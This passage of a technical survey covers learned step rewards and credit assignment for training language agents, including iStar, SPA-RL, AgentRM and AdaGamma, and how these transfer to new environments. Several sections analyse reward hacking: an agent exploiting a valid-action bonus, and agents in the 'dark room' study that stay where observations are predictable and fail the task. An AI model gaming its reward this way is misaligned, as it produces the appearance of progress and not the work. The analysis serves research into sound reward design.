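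Step scores can also come from demonstrations, without an outcome reward. Choudhury's InversePRM trains a model to tell an expert's turns from the agent's own, using the difference between the score of one turn and γ times the score of the next. With 10,000 expert attempts, it brought the household agent to 82.8% after one round, compared with 73.9% for the outcome-based method. Zhang describes a related method, StepAgent, which infers what an expert was aiming for from the expert's turns and makes the tasks harder as the agent improves.

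### A critic that learns alongside the agent

A process reward model usually stays fixed while the agent trains on it, so its scores become outdated as the agent changes. *Actor-critic* methods update both together. In *Turn-PPO*, the critic is a second language model with a numerical output. After each tool result, it reads the whole history and predicts the discounted return R(n) from turn n onwards. Training minimises

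½·(V(n) − R(n))²

where V(n) is its prediction. The score for a middle turn compares the predictions before and after it, and the score for the last turn N compares the final reward with the last prediction:

δ(n) = γ·V(n+1) − V(n), and δ(N) = r − V(N)

The advantage of a turn is then its δ plus γλ times the advantage of the next turn. Every token in the turn gets this same advantage.

Many implementations have the critic make a prediction after every token instead of once per turn. According to *Turn-PPO*, this makes the critic's predictions harder, because the history usually grows by a single token between them but sometimes by an entire web page. Predicting once per turn avoids this problem and requires no extra computation.

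Training with a learned critic still penalises extra turns if γ is below 1. Suppose the agent reads a page that leaves its prospects unchanged, so the critic predicts 0.6 both before and after. At γ = 1, δ for that turn is 0. At γ = 0.95, it is 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.03. A more accurate critic would not remove this penalty, because it comes from the discount. *Turn-PPO* criticises other methods for needing manually tuned weights on turn-level credit. Its critic needs no such weight, but γ and λ still have to be set by hand.

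### Comparing the probabilities of two models

A step reward can also come from the probabilities that two language models give to the same action. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, introduced iStar, which trains a second copy of the agent to favour the actions found in successful attempts. The *implicit reward* of an action is

r = β·log(p_new / p_old)

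where p_new is the probability that the second model gives the action and p_old is the agent's own. With β = 0.05, an action that goes from 20% to 40% earns about +0.035, and one that falls from 20% to 10% earns about −0.035.

The second model learns from pairs of attempts at the same task, one better than the other. Nobody labels individual turns. If R is the sum of an attempt's implicit rewards, training minimises

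−log σ(R_better − R_worse)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This pushes the total for the better attempt above the total for the worse one. In the store, an attempt counts as good if its success score is above 0. In a simulation of social conversations, it has to score above 6 out of 10 with a language-model judge, which is another number that someone had to choose.

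iStar then normalises the step rewards of all turns in a group of eight attempts and adds them to the usual whole-attempt advantage:

advantage of a turn = whole-attempt advantage + α·(normalised step reward)

Liu and colleagues set α to 1 and deduct 0.1 for invalid actions in the store and in a visual version of Sokoban. Normalisation gives the step rewards the same spread whether or not they contain useful information. At α = 1, a poorly trained second model can therefore influence training as much as a good one. If all eight attempts have the same outcome, the step rewards are the only training signal.

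With iStar, a 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 86.5% of store tasks, compared with 77.4% for the same algorithm on outcome rewards alone and 84.1% for the page-level comparison of Feng and colleagues. In Sokoban, the corresponding figures were 91.7%, 86.3% and 85.9%. In conversation, scores on a ten-point scale rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16, or by about 2% and 7%. The paper describes these gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points as 14% and 48%.

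Liu and colleagues also used Sokoban for a rare direct comparison between hand-set and learned step rewards. The game's hand-set rewards are +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off and −0.1 for every step. In single training runs, the agent succeeded 85.9% of the time with outcome rewards only, 87.5% with the game's step rewards and 93.0% with iStar's learned ones. The agent was trained and tested in the same game, so the comparison doesn't show which reward would still work in a different environment.

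Other comparisons are less favourable to implicit rewards. Xia and colleagues built an implicit version of AgentRM from 16 attempts per task. In the training environments, it matched the tree-search version on household tasks but scored about five points lower on the store and science tasks. The lower score may be acceptable given that the implicit version needs far fewer rollouts. For chat responses, Nikulkov found that an implicit model with 32 billion parameters picked the better of two complete responses 82.6% of the time, while a model trained to predict the final reward from every point in a response did so 93.6% of the time. Unlike iStar's, neither implicit model was updated alongside an agent, which may account for part of the difference.

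*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* scores each step by the log-ratio between an agent already trained by reinforcement learning and the model it started from, so there is no separate reward model to train.

### Splitting the final reward

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-RL*, train a model to divide the final reward among the turns. An agent that has learned from expert demonstrations makes ten attempts at each task. A language model with a small added network then assigns every turn a contribution c(t), and training minimises the squared difference between the sum of the contributions and the outcome:

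(c(1) + c(2) + … + c(T) − R)²

The loss applies only to the sum of the contributions, so many different splits fit equally well. For the successful sneaker purchase, contributions of 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 add up to 1, as do five zeros followed by a 1, which is the original outcome reward. A useful split has to come from patterns across many attempts. For example, attempts in which the agent opens a product with the wrong description usually fail.

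An experiment in the simulated household suggests that the model finds such patterns. Agents trained with its contributions outperformed agents trained with Monte Carlo step estimates, random step rewards, or the final reward divided equally among the turns. Agents trained with the random or equal rewards did no better than agents trained with the final reward alone.

Wang and colleagues developed the method because they doubted that a critic could carry a final reward back over many turns. They show that, under certain assumptions, the advantage of an early turn shrinks by a factor of γλ for every turn that follows. But their proof assumes that the expected final reward is the same in every state, which means no action has changed the chance of success. If a critic's prediction of the final reward rises from 0.6 to 0.8 when the agent opens the right product, that turn gets credit immediately.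 Their doubt is more convincing early in training, before the critic has learned to tell good states from bad ones.

They also argue that dividing up the reward leaves the training objective unchanged. This is true if there is no discount and the contributions add up exactly to the outcome. With a discount, credit moved to earlier turns loses less value, so the division changes the total.

A larger change comes from a bonus they add for every action that the environment can execute:

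reward for a turn = 1·c(t) + 0.5·g(t)

where g(t) is 1 for a valid action and 0 otherwise. Household tasks take eight turns on average and allow up to 20. Without a discount, a success in eight valid turns earns about 1 + 4 = 5, while a failure in 20 valid turns earns 10. Even at γ = 0.95, the failure earns about 6.4 and the success at most 4.4. An agent that fully optimised this reward would keep making valid moves and avoid finishing the task.

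The trained agent did not behave this way. It succeeded in 79.1% of the household test tasks, compared with 73.9% for ordinary training with a critic. Its training started with a fairly capable agent and passed through the data only once, which may have left little opportunity to exploit the bonus. Removing either the bonus or the learned contributions lowered success to 77.6%. That is a difference of two tasks out of 134, too few to show that either part matters on its own.

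Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model needs tuning for each domain. *T2SPO* (2026) avoids training a scoring model. It gives examples from past successes to a frozen general-purpose regression model, which uses them to estimate each step's progress.

### The two routes again

On the insurance website, the hasty route succeeds 60% of the time and the careful one 90%, so a perfect undiscounted learned estimate of success is 0.6 for the hasty route and 0.9 for the careful one. These estimates don't change when the site adds confirmation pages and both routes double in length, so the careful route still scores higher.

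This result depends on training without a discount. A perfect critic trained on the new site with γ = 0.97 would predict about 0.33 for the hasty route and 0.27 for the careful one, reproducing the reversal that the hand-set discount causes. Any model trained on targets with γ below 1 learns to penalize longer routes.

The stable ranking also assumes that the agent completes the longer forms as reliably as the short ones. As Nikulkov points out for text, such an estimate describes what happens when a particular model continues, not the quality of the work so far. If the extra pages lead the agent to make more mistakes on the careful route, the estimate for that route should fall, which would be useful information. But a promising first step can also look worthless if the agent is not yet skilled enough to follow it up.

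Removing the discount also has a drawback. Two routes that both succeed 90% of the time get the same estimate of 0.9, even if one takes 20 turns and the other takes 40. A detour that doesn't change the chance of success gets a step reward of zero, so nothing discourages it until the turn limit is close. Agents may still become faster as they learn to avoid mistakes, and attempts did get shorter during training with iStar.

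### The numbers that remain

Every one of these methods replaces some hand-set step rewards, and every one keeps coefficients of its own.

| Method | What the model learns | Numbers a designer still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRM (Xia and colleagues) | Average outcome in a search tree | Exploration constant, number of rollouts, minimum visits |
| AgentPRM (Choudhury) | Average return after an action | γ, weight on staying close to the previous agent, weight on a reference agent |
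| AgentPRM (Xi and colleagues) | Chance of success and its change | γ, λ, weight on progress |
| *Turn-PPO* | Expected return from each turn | γ, λ |
| iStar (Liu and colleagues) | Log-ratio of two models | β, weight on step rewards, penalty for invalid actions |
| SPA (Wang and colleagues) | Contributions that add up to the outcome | γ, λ, weights on contributions and valid actions |

Some of these numbers are riskier than others. The discount γ and a bonus or penalty for every action, such as SPA's 0.5 for a valid move, change the goal itself, so even a perfect critic cannot correct for them.

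λ is safer. If the critic's predictions are accurate, every λ gives the same advantage on average, and the choice affects only the amount of noise. An inaccurate critic makes λ more important, because a low value relies more on the critic's errors. Critics are likely to be least accurate in a new environment, so λ may need retuning there too. The designers of GRAFT, for example, chose three different values of λ for household chores, shopping and search.

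The β in iStar's implicit reward largely cancels out of the final advantages, since normalisation removes the overall scale. But β still affects how the second model learns, because with a smaller β, the same difference between a good and a bad attempt requires a larger change in that model's probabilities.

The weight on the learned term is harder to dismiss, because it determines how much the step scores count in training relative to the actual outcome. The right balance depends on how accurate the scores are, which can vary between environments. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) sets this weight to 1 for household tasks and 0.3 for the online store.

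## How learned estimates hold up in new environments

A step score is learned from attempts in particular environments, but a developer may want to use it in others. The best evidence that this can work comes from AgentRM, a reward model that Xia and colleagues trained on search trees from the online store, the simulated household and the science simulation. They tested it on nine tasks, six of which it had not been trained on.

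The agent in this test was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and no fine-tuning on agent tasks. It made five attempts at each task, and AgentRM picked one. The average score rose from 52.7 for a single attempt to 61.5.

| Task | In AgentRM's training? | One attempt | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online store | Yes | 57.8 | 62.4 |
| Household (ALFWorld) | Yes | 51.1 | 67.7 |
| Science experiments | Yes | 48.5 | 50.1 |
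| Grid-world instructions (BabyAI) | No | 52.1 | 70.6 |
| Text adventures (Jericho) | No | 22.5 | 30.0 |
| Planning games (PDDL) | No | 37.7 | 33.3 |
| Maze | No | 52.0 | 80.0 |
| Looking things up with tools | No | 76.1 | 82.1 |
| Editing to-do lists and spreadsheets | No | 41.6 | 43.9 |

The average gain, weighted by the number of test cases, was about 10 points on the six new tasks and 8 on the three familiar ones. Much of the gain on the new tasks came from BabyAI, which resembles the household and science tasks and makes up over a third of the new test cases. Without BabyAI, that gain is about 5 points.

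When the same Llama model chose among the five attempts without any reward training, the average was 52.1, slightly lower than for a single attempt, so having five attempts to choose from did not produce the gain by itself.

In the planning games, the attempts AgentRM chose did worse than a single attempt. When Xia and colleagues gave it pairs of states from these games, it picked the one closer to the goal 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the untrained judge. For to-do lists and spreadsheets, AgentRM's figure was 58%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Its scores were still of some use in the planning games, since using them to choose among partial attempts at every turn raised the score there to 41.4.

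A reward model can also become less reliable when the agent changes. AgentRM learned from attempts by one small model, yet it raised the average score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by 12.6 points. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average rose by 7.2 points, but the score for looking things up fell from 80.0 to 48.3. The environment was the same for both agents, so the drop presumably occurred because the Qwen model's attempts looked different from those that AgentRM had learned to score.

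These tests did not use AgentRM as a reward for training. That would be a harder test, because the agent can learn to do whatever the score overrates, as happened in one of Choudhury's runs. Xia and colleagues also compared AgentRM with fine-tuned agents, not with hand-set rewards, so the results cannot show whether learned or hand-set rewards work better in a new environment.

### Reworded commands

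Xia and colleagues also altered the household environment. In four versions they changed only the commands, for example by replacing "go to" with "move to" or deleting the space between an object's name and its number. In a fifth condition they kept the original commands but removed household data from training. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Agent | Original commands | Average of four rewordings | No household data in training |
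|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGym | 61.9 | 37.5 | 5.9 |
| Agent-FLAN | 67.2 | 38.2 | 1.5 |
| AgentRefine | 44.8 | 50.4 | 44.8 |
| Untuned agent with AgentRM | 54.5 | 51.3 | 54.5 |

Averaged over all six conditions, including the original one, success was 52.4% with AgentRM and 36.3% with AgentGym. The rewordings did not hurt AgentRM, but they did not hurt AgentRefine either, which has no reward model. AgentGym and Agent-FLAN learned from household tasks, whereas AgentRefine and the agent that AgentRM guided did not. The stable results may therefore come from leaving the agent untuned on such tasks rather than from the learned reward. Separating the two explanations would require the untuned agent's results on the reworded commands without AgentRM.

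The fifth condition adds little because it seems to change only the agent's training. AgentRM had also learned from household data, and retraining it would probably have changed the score at least slightly, but the score with AgentRM is identical to the original one.

More importantly, a plan that worked before the rewording still works afterwards. Heating a mug "using" the microwave takes the same turns as heating it "with" the microwave. Adding confirmation pages to a website changes how many turns a task takes and what each turn achieves, and these results provide little evidence about that kind of change.

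When Xia and colleagues removed the environment's responses from AgentRM's input, its average score hardly changed, from 61.5 to 61.2. Removing the agent's written reasoning as well lowered the average only to 58.3, but the maze score fell from 80 to 44. AgentRM thus relies mostly on the text of the actions. This reduces the compute it needs, but a reward model that makes little use of the responses could fail to detect that a familiar click now leads to a different page.

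### Scores that stop tracking progress

A more direct test is to compare the step scores with true progress in an unfamiliar environment. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, trained a separate reward model for each of five text environments: the store, the household, the science simulation, TextWorld and a block-stacking puzzle. They then ran every model in all five. Their measure of error was

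D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the predicted and the true progress over the turns of an attempt. D is 0 for perfect predictions and about 0.71 for predictions unrelated to progress.

On average, the error was 138% higher in environments outside a model's training. The model trained on the store had an error of 0.24 in the store and 0.71 in the household, TextWorld and the block puzzle, so its scores there had essentially no connection with progress. Shen and colleagues also included a naive baseline whose score keeps rising. The trained model did worse than that baseline in 16 of the 20 transfers to a new environment.

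Training a single model on all five environments reduced the average error to 0.28. One model can therefore handle several environments, but this error was measured only on environments it had trained on.

The contrast with AgentRM is smaller than it seems. AgentRM was trained on three environments instead of one, and its versions trained on a single environment also did worse on most tasks. Its base model was about five times as large. Its task was also easier, because picking the best of five attempts requires only a rough ranking, while D measures whether the score rises and falls at the right turns.

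The training labels may also have contributed to the poor transfer. Shen and colleagues labelled turn t of an expert's T-turn attempt with a progress of t/T, so the learned reward still contains a hand-set convention. In a five-turn purchase, each turn adds 0.2 to progress, whether it finds the right product or picks a size. A model can fit such labels by recognising which actions usually come late, such as clicking "buy", but this does not help it with kitchen tasks.

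### A wrong reward that still worked

Bad scores do not always lead to bad behaviour, as a study that predates language agents illustrates. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward model on a small grid in which an agent walks to a goal square in one of two corners. The true reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and the learned reward matched it closely in this environment.

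The model had instead learned to return 1 whenever no goal was visible and 0 whenever one was. An agent that reaches the goal covers it, so the goal disappears from view. When Michaud and colleagues erased the goal from the picture, the model returned a value close to 1, as if the agent had reached the goal.

They then put goals in both corners. Reaching one goal now left the other in view, so the model gave about 0 for success and slightly less than 0 for everything else. Agents trained on this reward still did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, because success scored higher than failure. Michaud and colleagues point out that the agents would do badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because the learned reward would send them straight to it.

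Correlation ignores shifts and changes of scale, so by that measure the reward on the two-goal grid would look nearly perfect. The errors that Shen and colleagues found in the five text environments are more serious than such a shift, because the scores often failed to rise when the agent made progress.

A similar shortcut appeared in the video game *Seaquest*. The reward model relied mostly on the score display, and its output became noisy when Michaud and colleagues hid the display. In *Breakout*, where the display updates one step too late to be useful, the model relied on the ball, and hiding the display did not affect it. Both models predicted rewards correctly in the original games, so testing them there would not have revealed which one depended on the display.

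### Recognising the goal

An earlier study, *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018), had a more encouraging result. It trained agents to arrange coloured blocks on a grid according to instructions, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. The reward model learned to distinguish examples of finished arrangements from the states the agent produced. It gave a reward of 1 when its estimated probability that a state was a finished arrangement was above 0.5.

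The agent succeeded 99.5% of the time in this way, close to the 99.9% of the best agent trained on the true reward. Bahdanau and colleagues then changed the environment and let the agent keep learning from the existing reward model. They report that the agent adapted without new examples.

The design helps explain this. The model read only the state, not the actions that led to it, so it learned what a finished arrangement looks like rather than how to build one. A red circle above a blue square is still correct even if moving the blocks becomes harder. A step score for a language agent, however, usually estimates the chance of eventual success, which depends on what the agent can do next and how the environment responds. Redesigning a website can therefore make the step score wrong even if what counts as a successful purchase hasn't changed.

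Even this reward had a number that needed tuning. As the agent improved, more of its states were correct arrangements, but the training procedure still labelled them as failures. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore discarded the states that the reward model scored highest and used only the rest, a fixed share, as examples of failure. Keeping 25% worked well. With larger shares, the agent learned faster at first but got worse after 100 to 200 million steps. They recommend tuning the share for each task.

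### Why implicit rewards depend on wording

An *explicit* reward comes from a small output layer added to the language model, which turns the model's internal representation of a response into a score. Implicit rewards, such as iStar's, don't use this layer. They can share the same base model, training data and loss as explicit rewards, but researchers have found that they often transfer worse.

One proposed reason was that an implicit model has to learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* with a puzzle about finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. An implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99% of the time but could not produce a single correct one, so learning to recognise good answers evidently does not require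 learning to produce them.

Razin and colleagues argue that implicit models depend more on exact wording than explicit models do. Training an implicit model raises the probability of the exact words in a good response, which can make other suitable words less likely. A paraphrase can therefore lose score even though it means the same thing. An explicit model scores a response from its internal representation, which is usually similar for responses with similar meanings. The researchers also prove that, in a simplified setting with one-word responses and fixed representations, an implicit model can do no better than chance on words absent from its training.

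The effect can be large. In an experiment with statements of agreement and disagreement, both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, ranking the paraphrases almost exactly backwards.

Larger experiments on chat and mathematics had more mixed results. The table shows how often each kind of model ranked the better of two responses higher.

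| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75% | 65% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 67% | 60% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97% | 97% |
| Mathematics | Differently written mathematics | 99% | 52% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

Implicit models did worse when the wording changed but as well or better when the subject changed. In the last row, both kinds scored close to chance.

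The advantage on new subjects may not extend to language agents. When the implicit version of AgentRM guided the untuned agent, the agent scored lower than with the explicit version on all nine tasks, including the six new ones. In the science simulation, the implicit version lowered the agent's score from 48.5 to 35.4. The two versions were trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward type.

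A developer who reuses a fixed implicit model could have more trouble with a store that relabels its buttons than with a new category of products. iStar is less exposed to this problem during training because it keeps updating its implicit model on fresh attempts.

### Training a critic in each environment

A developer can train a new critic in each environment instead of moving a learned estimate between them. Each critic then has to become accurate from the attempts available in its environment, which is harder in some environments than in others.

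*GEM* compares four training algorithms in eight environments. PPO, the only one with a critic, achieved the best returns in the long and complex Sudoku environment but did poorly in Minesweeper. The paper attributes the first result to a well-trained critic and the second to the difficulty of training one reliably. This is plausible, but the comparison measures the agents' returns, not the critics' accuracy. PPO may have done worse in Minesweeper because identical-looking boards can hide mines in different places, whereas a Sudoku grid shows everything the critic needs.

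GRPO did well on the three single-turn reasoning tasks but fell behind in number guessing and Sudoku, where the environment rewards individual turns but GRPO gives all turns the same advantage. The most consistent method was the version of REINFORCE that normalises returns across the whole training batch and uses no learned estimate. It matched or beat both PPO and GRPO nearly everywhere, partly because a critic adds less when a game already gives informative rewards at each turn.

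### Small scores that take over training

The way a training algorithm processes step scores can do more damage than errors in the scores themselves. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, rewarded agents for predicting what they would observe next. At each turn, the agent predicted its location, whether objects would be visible and the state of any container. A fixed rule compared this prediction with the actual observation and gave an accuracy Φ between 0 and 1. The reward for the turn was

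λ × (Φ(t) − Φ(t−1)), with λ = 0.1

Like potential-based bonuses, these rewards cancel over an attempt, so they add up to at most 0.1, while completing a household task earned 10. Yet in the household environment, agents with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all learned to stay where nothing surprising happened. They ended up with perfect predictions, but their attempts ran to the 50-turn limit and none succeeded.

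The cause was GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a group where every attempt fails, the prediction rewards account for most of the differences in reward, so the division cancels λ, just as it cancels the size of a small penalty when every attempt succeeds. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in the failing groups, compared with about 0.1 without the division. Reducing λ tenfold changed neither the size of these advantages nor the result.

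Removing the division raised the 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 1% to 51.6%, slightly above the 49.5% from ordinary training. But an agent trained with neither the division nor the prediction reward reached 52.6%, so the prediction reward did not improve the result.

The same reward failed differently in the online store. In a version with 1,000 products, it held the agent back from the start. In the full store, the agent kept pace with an ordinarily trained one for about 60 steps before its performance collapsed, so a short trial would not have shown the problem.

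A rule computed the prediction reward and a designer fixed its weight, so it was not a learned estimate. However, learned step scores go through the same kind of normalisation. An agent is likely to fail more often in a new environment, so more groups will contain only failures. Step scores then have the most influence in the environment that the reward model's training covered least.

One of Wang's controls used random rewards with the same spread as the prediction rewards, which shows what might happen if the scores carried no information. Success fell to 23.4%, though the agent did not collapse completely. Normalising the step scores separately from the outcome and capping their size also prevented a collapse, but success was still below that of ordinary training.

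Wang also used the correct predictions as extra training text instead of as a reward. In the first run, success rose to 69.3% with the correct predictions, 76.0% with shuffled predictions, and 73.4% with random words in the same format. The improvement therefore came from the extra training rather than the information in the predictions. An improvement after adding a learned signal is weak evidence that the signal is accurate, unless the researchers also test a meaningless signal, as in the SPA experiments with random step rewards.

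### Retraining the reward model along with the agent

If a fixed reward model becomes outdated in a new environment, an obvious remedy is to keep training it there. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, train the agent and the reward model together and also adjust the tasks. The reward model is a language model that evaluates each step three times and votes +1 or −1. The reward for a step is

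R = outcome + λ × (average vote)

where the outcome is +1 or −1 and λ is 1. Each vote in turn earns the reward model R × vote, so it benefits from votes that agree with the combined judgement. When the agent succeeds on more than 80% or fewer than 20% of its attempts at a task, another language model rewrites the task to make it harder or easier.

The table shows success on held-out tasks. For desktop software, Wang and colleagues held out browser tasks and tasks that span several applications.

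| What they trained or adapted | Desktop software | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.1% | 44.9% |
| Agent only | 19.8% | 59.3% |
| Agent and reward model | 20.0% | 61.8% |
| Agent, reward model and tasks | 21.3% | 63.6% |

Most of the improvement came from training the agent with a fixed reward model. Retraining the reward model added 0.2 points on new desktop tasks (less than one of the 139 test tasks) and 2.5 points on new household tasks (about three of 134). It added more on tasks like those in training, 1.3 and 4.5 points respectively. The environments themselves worked as before, so these results do not show how well the method works when the environment changes.

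The retrained reward model's step scores were also still weak predictors of an attempt's outcome. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 60% on desktop tasks and from 60% to 63% on household tasks.

The training rule limits how well the reward model can correct its mistakes. The rule compares the model's three votes on a step with one another, so a step on which all three agree provides no training signal, even if they are all wrong. If all three votes were wrong in the same way on a redesigned page, the model would learn nothing directly from them and could improve only through what it learned from other steps.

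The weight λ is also set by hand. In the household environment, the agent's success rate was 48.0% at λ = 0.25, 54.1% at λ = 1 and 53.3% at λ = 4. λ = 1 also gave good results with desktop software, but the comparison of weights covers only the household.

Retraining also needs a reliable way to check outcomes in the new environment. This need may shrink later on, since an agent trained only on the improved reward model's step scores did better than one trained only on outcomes. But the reward model had itself learned from outcomes, so checks are still needed at the start.

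### A value model that reads other attempts

*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) puts information about a new environment in the value model's input, whereas retraining stores it in the model's parameters. To evaluate a partly finished solution to a mathematics problem, the model reads up to 32 other attempts at the same problem, each marked right or wrong. The share of correct attempts indicates how hard the problem is, and the attempts themselves show which approaches tend to work.

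The model's input must not include the attempt it is evaluating. If the input shows how that attempt ended, the model can predict the result perfectly from the first word. The prediction then never changes, so no step gets credit. When Manvi and colleagues included the attempt, the training error was zero and the values were useless.

When the model received the other attempts as input, its error was less than half that of an ordinary value model at the beginning, middle and end of a solution. Doubling the number of attempts reduced the model's loss by about 10%, with diminishing returns from each added attempt.

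Manvi and colleagues then trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on 1,024 sampled solutions, using each kind of critic. The weight λ sets how much later events count toward the credit for a step. At 0, only the immediate change in the critic's prediction counts, and at 0.99, the credit depends mostly on the final result. The table shows accuracy on two sets of competition problems.

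| Critic | λ | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 17.3% | 55.1% |
| Ordinary | 0 | 11.5% | 47.8% |
| Reads other attempts | 0.99 | 16.6% | 57.4% |
| Reads other attempts | 0 | 29.3% | 70.3% |

GRPO reached 19.0% and 58.1% with the same number of samples. The better critic helped a lot, but only at λ = 0. With the ordinary critic, λ = 0 made the results much worse. An inaccurate critic may therefore need a higher λ, and critics are more likely to be inaccurate in a new environment.

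In principle, this approach suits changing environments. If a store redesigns its pages, the attempts in the value model's input would come from the new pages and could show which clicks now lead to a purchase. Manvi and colleagues tested it only on mathematics, with one small model and a critic that stayed fixed while the agent learned, so the claim that it would work after an environment change is a conjecture.

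The method also faces practical obstacles. An agent's attempt can contain dozens of web pages, so reading many attempts at once requires a very long input. Some of the attempts must also succeed. Manvi and colleagues trained their agent on problems with both right and wrong solutions, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment may at first produce only failures, which would leave the value model with no examples of success.

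## Adapting the coefficients during training

Keeping a learned reward accurate in every new environment takes fresh data and reliable checks. A smaller remedy is to keep the reward's formula and use the training data to set some of its coefficients. For example, a small network can supply the discount, or the trainer can calculate the weight between two kinds of credit from results it already has.

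### A discount for each state

*AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single discount factor γ with a small neural network that maps the current state s to a discount γ(s). It limits the discount to between 0.9 and 0.999, which corresponds to a horizon of 10 to 1,000 steps. A later reward is multiplied by the discount of every state before it, so some steps can reduce it much more than others.

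In principle, this could prevent the reversal on the insurance website. Suppose the network gives the new confirmation pages a discount of 0.999 and all other pages 0.97. The careful route has ten more ordinary pages and ten more confirmation pages than the hasty one, so its relative value is multiplied by 0.97¹⁰ × 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.73. This is above the break-even ratio of 0.67, so the careful route still has the higher value. Whether a network would learn such discounts depends on what it is trained to do.

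Training the discount γ(s) to minimize the critic's error is the obvious objective, but it could reduce the discount to zero unless there is a lower limit. The error is the difference between the critic's prediction V(s) and the target r + γ(s)·V(s′), where r is the next reward and s′ is the next state. Lowering γ(s) makes the target depend less on the critic's uncertain prediction for the next state, which can reduce the error even when the future matters a great deal. With a discount of zero and a reward only at the end, the critic would correctly predict zero at every turn except the last, and would be useless for assigning credit.

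AdaGamma avoids this with a *return-consistency* objective, which trains the network to minimise

(r + γ(s)·V(s′) − G)²

G is the discounted sum of the next five rewards plus the critic's prediction for the state that follows them. G uses a separate reference discount, and training treats it as a fixed number. If r is 0, V(s′) is 0.8 and G is 0.76, the best γ(s) is 0.95.

This objective doesn't account for how much a user minds waiting. If the critic were already accurate for the reference discount, the best output would be that same discount in every state. Differences in the discount between states therefore come largely from inconsistencies in the critic's predictions. This suits a designer who discounts only to stabilize training, which is mainly how Wang and colleagues treat γ, but it doesn't help one who discounts because each turn costs money.

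### Robots and coupons

The AdaGamma experiments used small control networks, not language agents. The table shows average rewards in three simulated robot tasks with the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm.

| Task | Fixed γ = 0.9 | Best fixed γ tested | AdaGamma | Average learned γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation among hazards | 27.1 | 28.0 (γ = 0.98) | 28.3 | 0.9989 |
| Humanoid | 724 | 6,346 (γ = 0.98) | 6,908 | 0.9860 |
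| Four-legged "ant" | 1,223 | 3,779 (γ = 0.975) | 4,130 | 0.9733 |

The improvement was clear for the humanoid, but for the ant it was smaller than the variation between runs. In the navigation task, AdaGamma's main benefit was a lower safety cost, although that varied widely too.

Adapting the discount to the state may not explain these gains. The average discount in the navigation task was almost at its ceiling of 0.999, so it probably varied little between states. When Wang and colleagues trained the ant with PPO instead, the average was 0.9990, yet the agent scored 1,172, compared with 1,034 for a fixed discount of 0.999. That gap could be due to chance or to the discount's rise from 0.98 during training. The designers also still chose the discount's limits, and they raised the lower one to 0.97 for the ant with SAC.

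A separate experiment confirmed the collapse. When the network learned to reduce the critic's error in the navigation task, its discounts had a standard deviation across states of 0.0014, compared with 0.022 when it was trained for return consistency. Without extra penalties, the discount fell to the lower limit in every state. The reward dropped by only about 3%, because the navigation task is insensitive to the discount. On the humanoid, another method whose discount collapsed to 0.9 scored 616, about as badly as a fixed discount of 0.9.

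The navigation task was also meant to test how agents cope with shifted random seeds, but the paper reports no separate result for this.

The largest test was a four-week trial at JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery company. About a million users received coupons chosen either by standard SAC or by SAC with AdaGamma. The AdaGamma group placed more orders in response to the recommendations throughout the trial, and the two groups' overall discount rates differed by less than 0.1%. Wang and colleagues call the gain statistically significant but give its size only as a plotted curve. The trial did not test whether a better fixed discount factor would have done as well. The reward kept three hand-set weights, on absolute order growth, relative order growth and the cost of deep discounts.

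### Choosing among ten discounts

Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, measured how the best discount changed with the environment. Their agent collects 40 rewards on a grid. When the rewards lay close together in two clusters, the best of ten discounts was 0.938, a horizon of about 16 steps. When the rewards were more spread out, it was 0.969, or about 32 steps. The agent, algorithm and number of rewards stayed the same, so this is cleaner evidence than a comparison between separate studies, although the agent was a simple table of values.

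Their remedy is to learn a value function for each of the ten discounts and let a small network mix these functions according to the state. They train the network itself with γ = 1, so its objective is the total reward. Samiei and colleagues then switched the agent between three tasks, changing every 4,000 episodes, and it kept earning 36 to 40 of the 40 available points. In the last task, however, the network in only four runs favoured discounts that had worked well on their own, and in five others it favoured worse ones.

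The researchers also helped the agent at each switch by resetting its exploration rate and giving it a starting learning rate they had tuned for the new task. A developer whose website changes without warning could not do this.

### How much to trust the comparison of single turns

Language agents trained by group comparison have no critic from which to learn a discount. Researchers have instead adapted the weight that balances credit from comparing whole attempts against credit from comparing actions taken in the same state. Feng and colleagues fix this weight at 1.

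*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a method, GACA, that sets the weight separately for each turn:

credit = (1 − λ) × whole-attempt credit + λ × same-state credit

λ = 0.5 + 0.25·c, up to a maximum of 1

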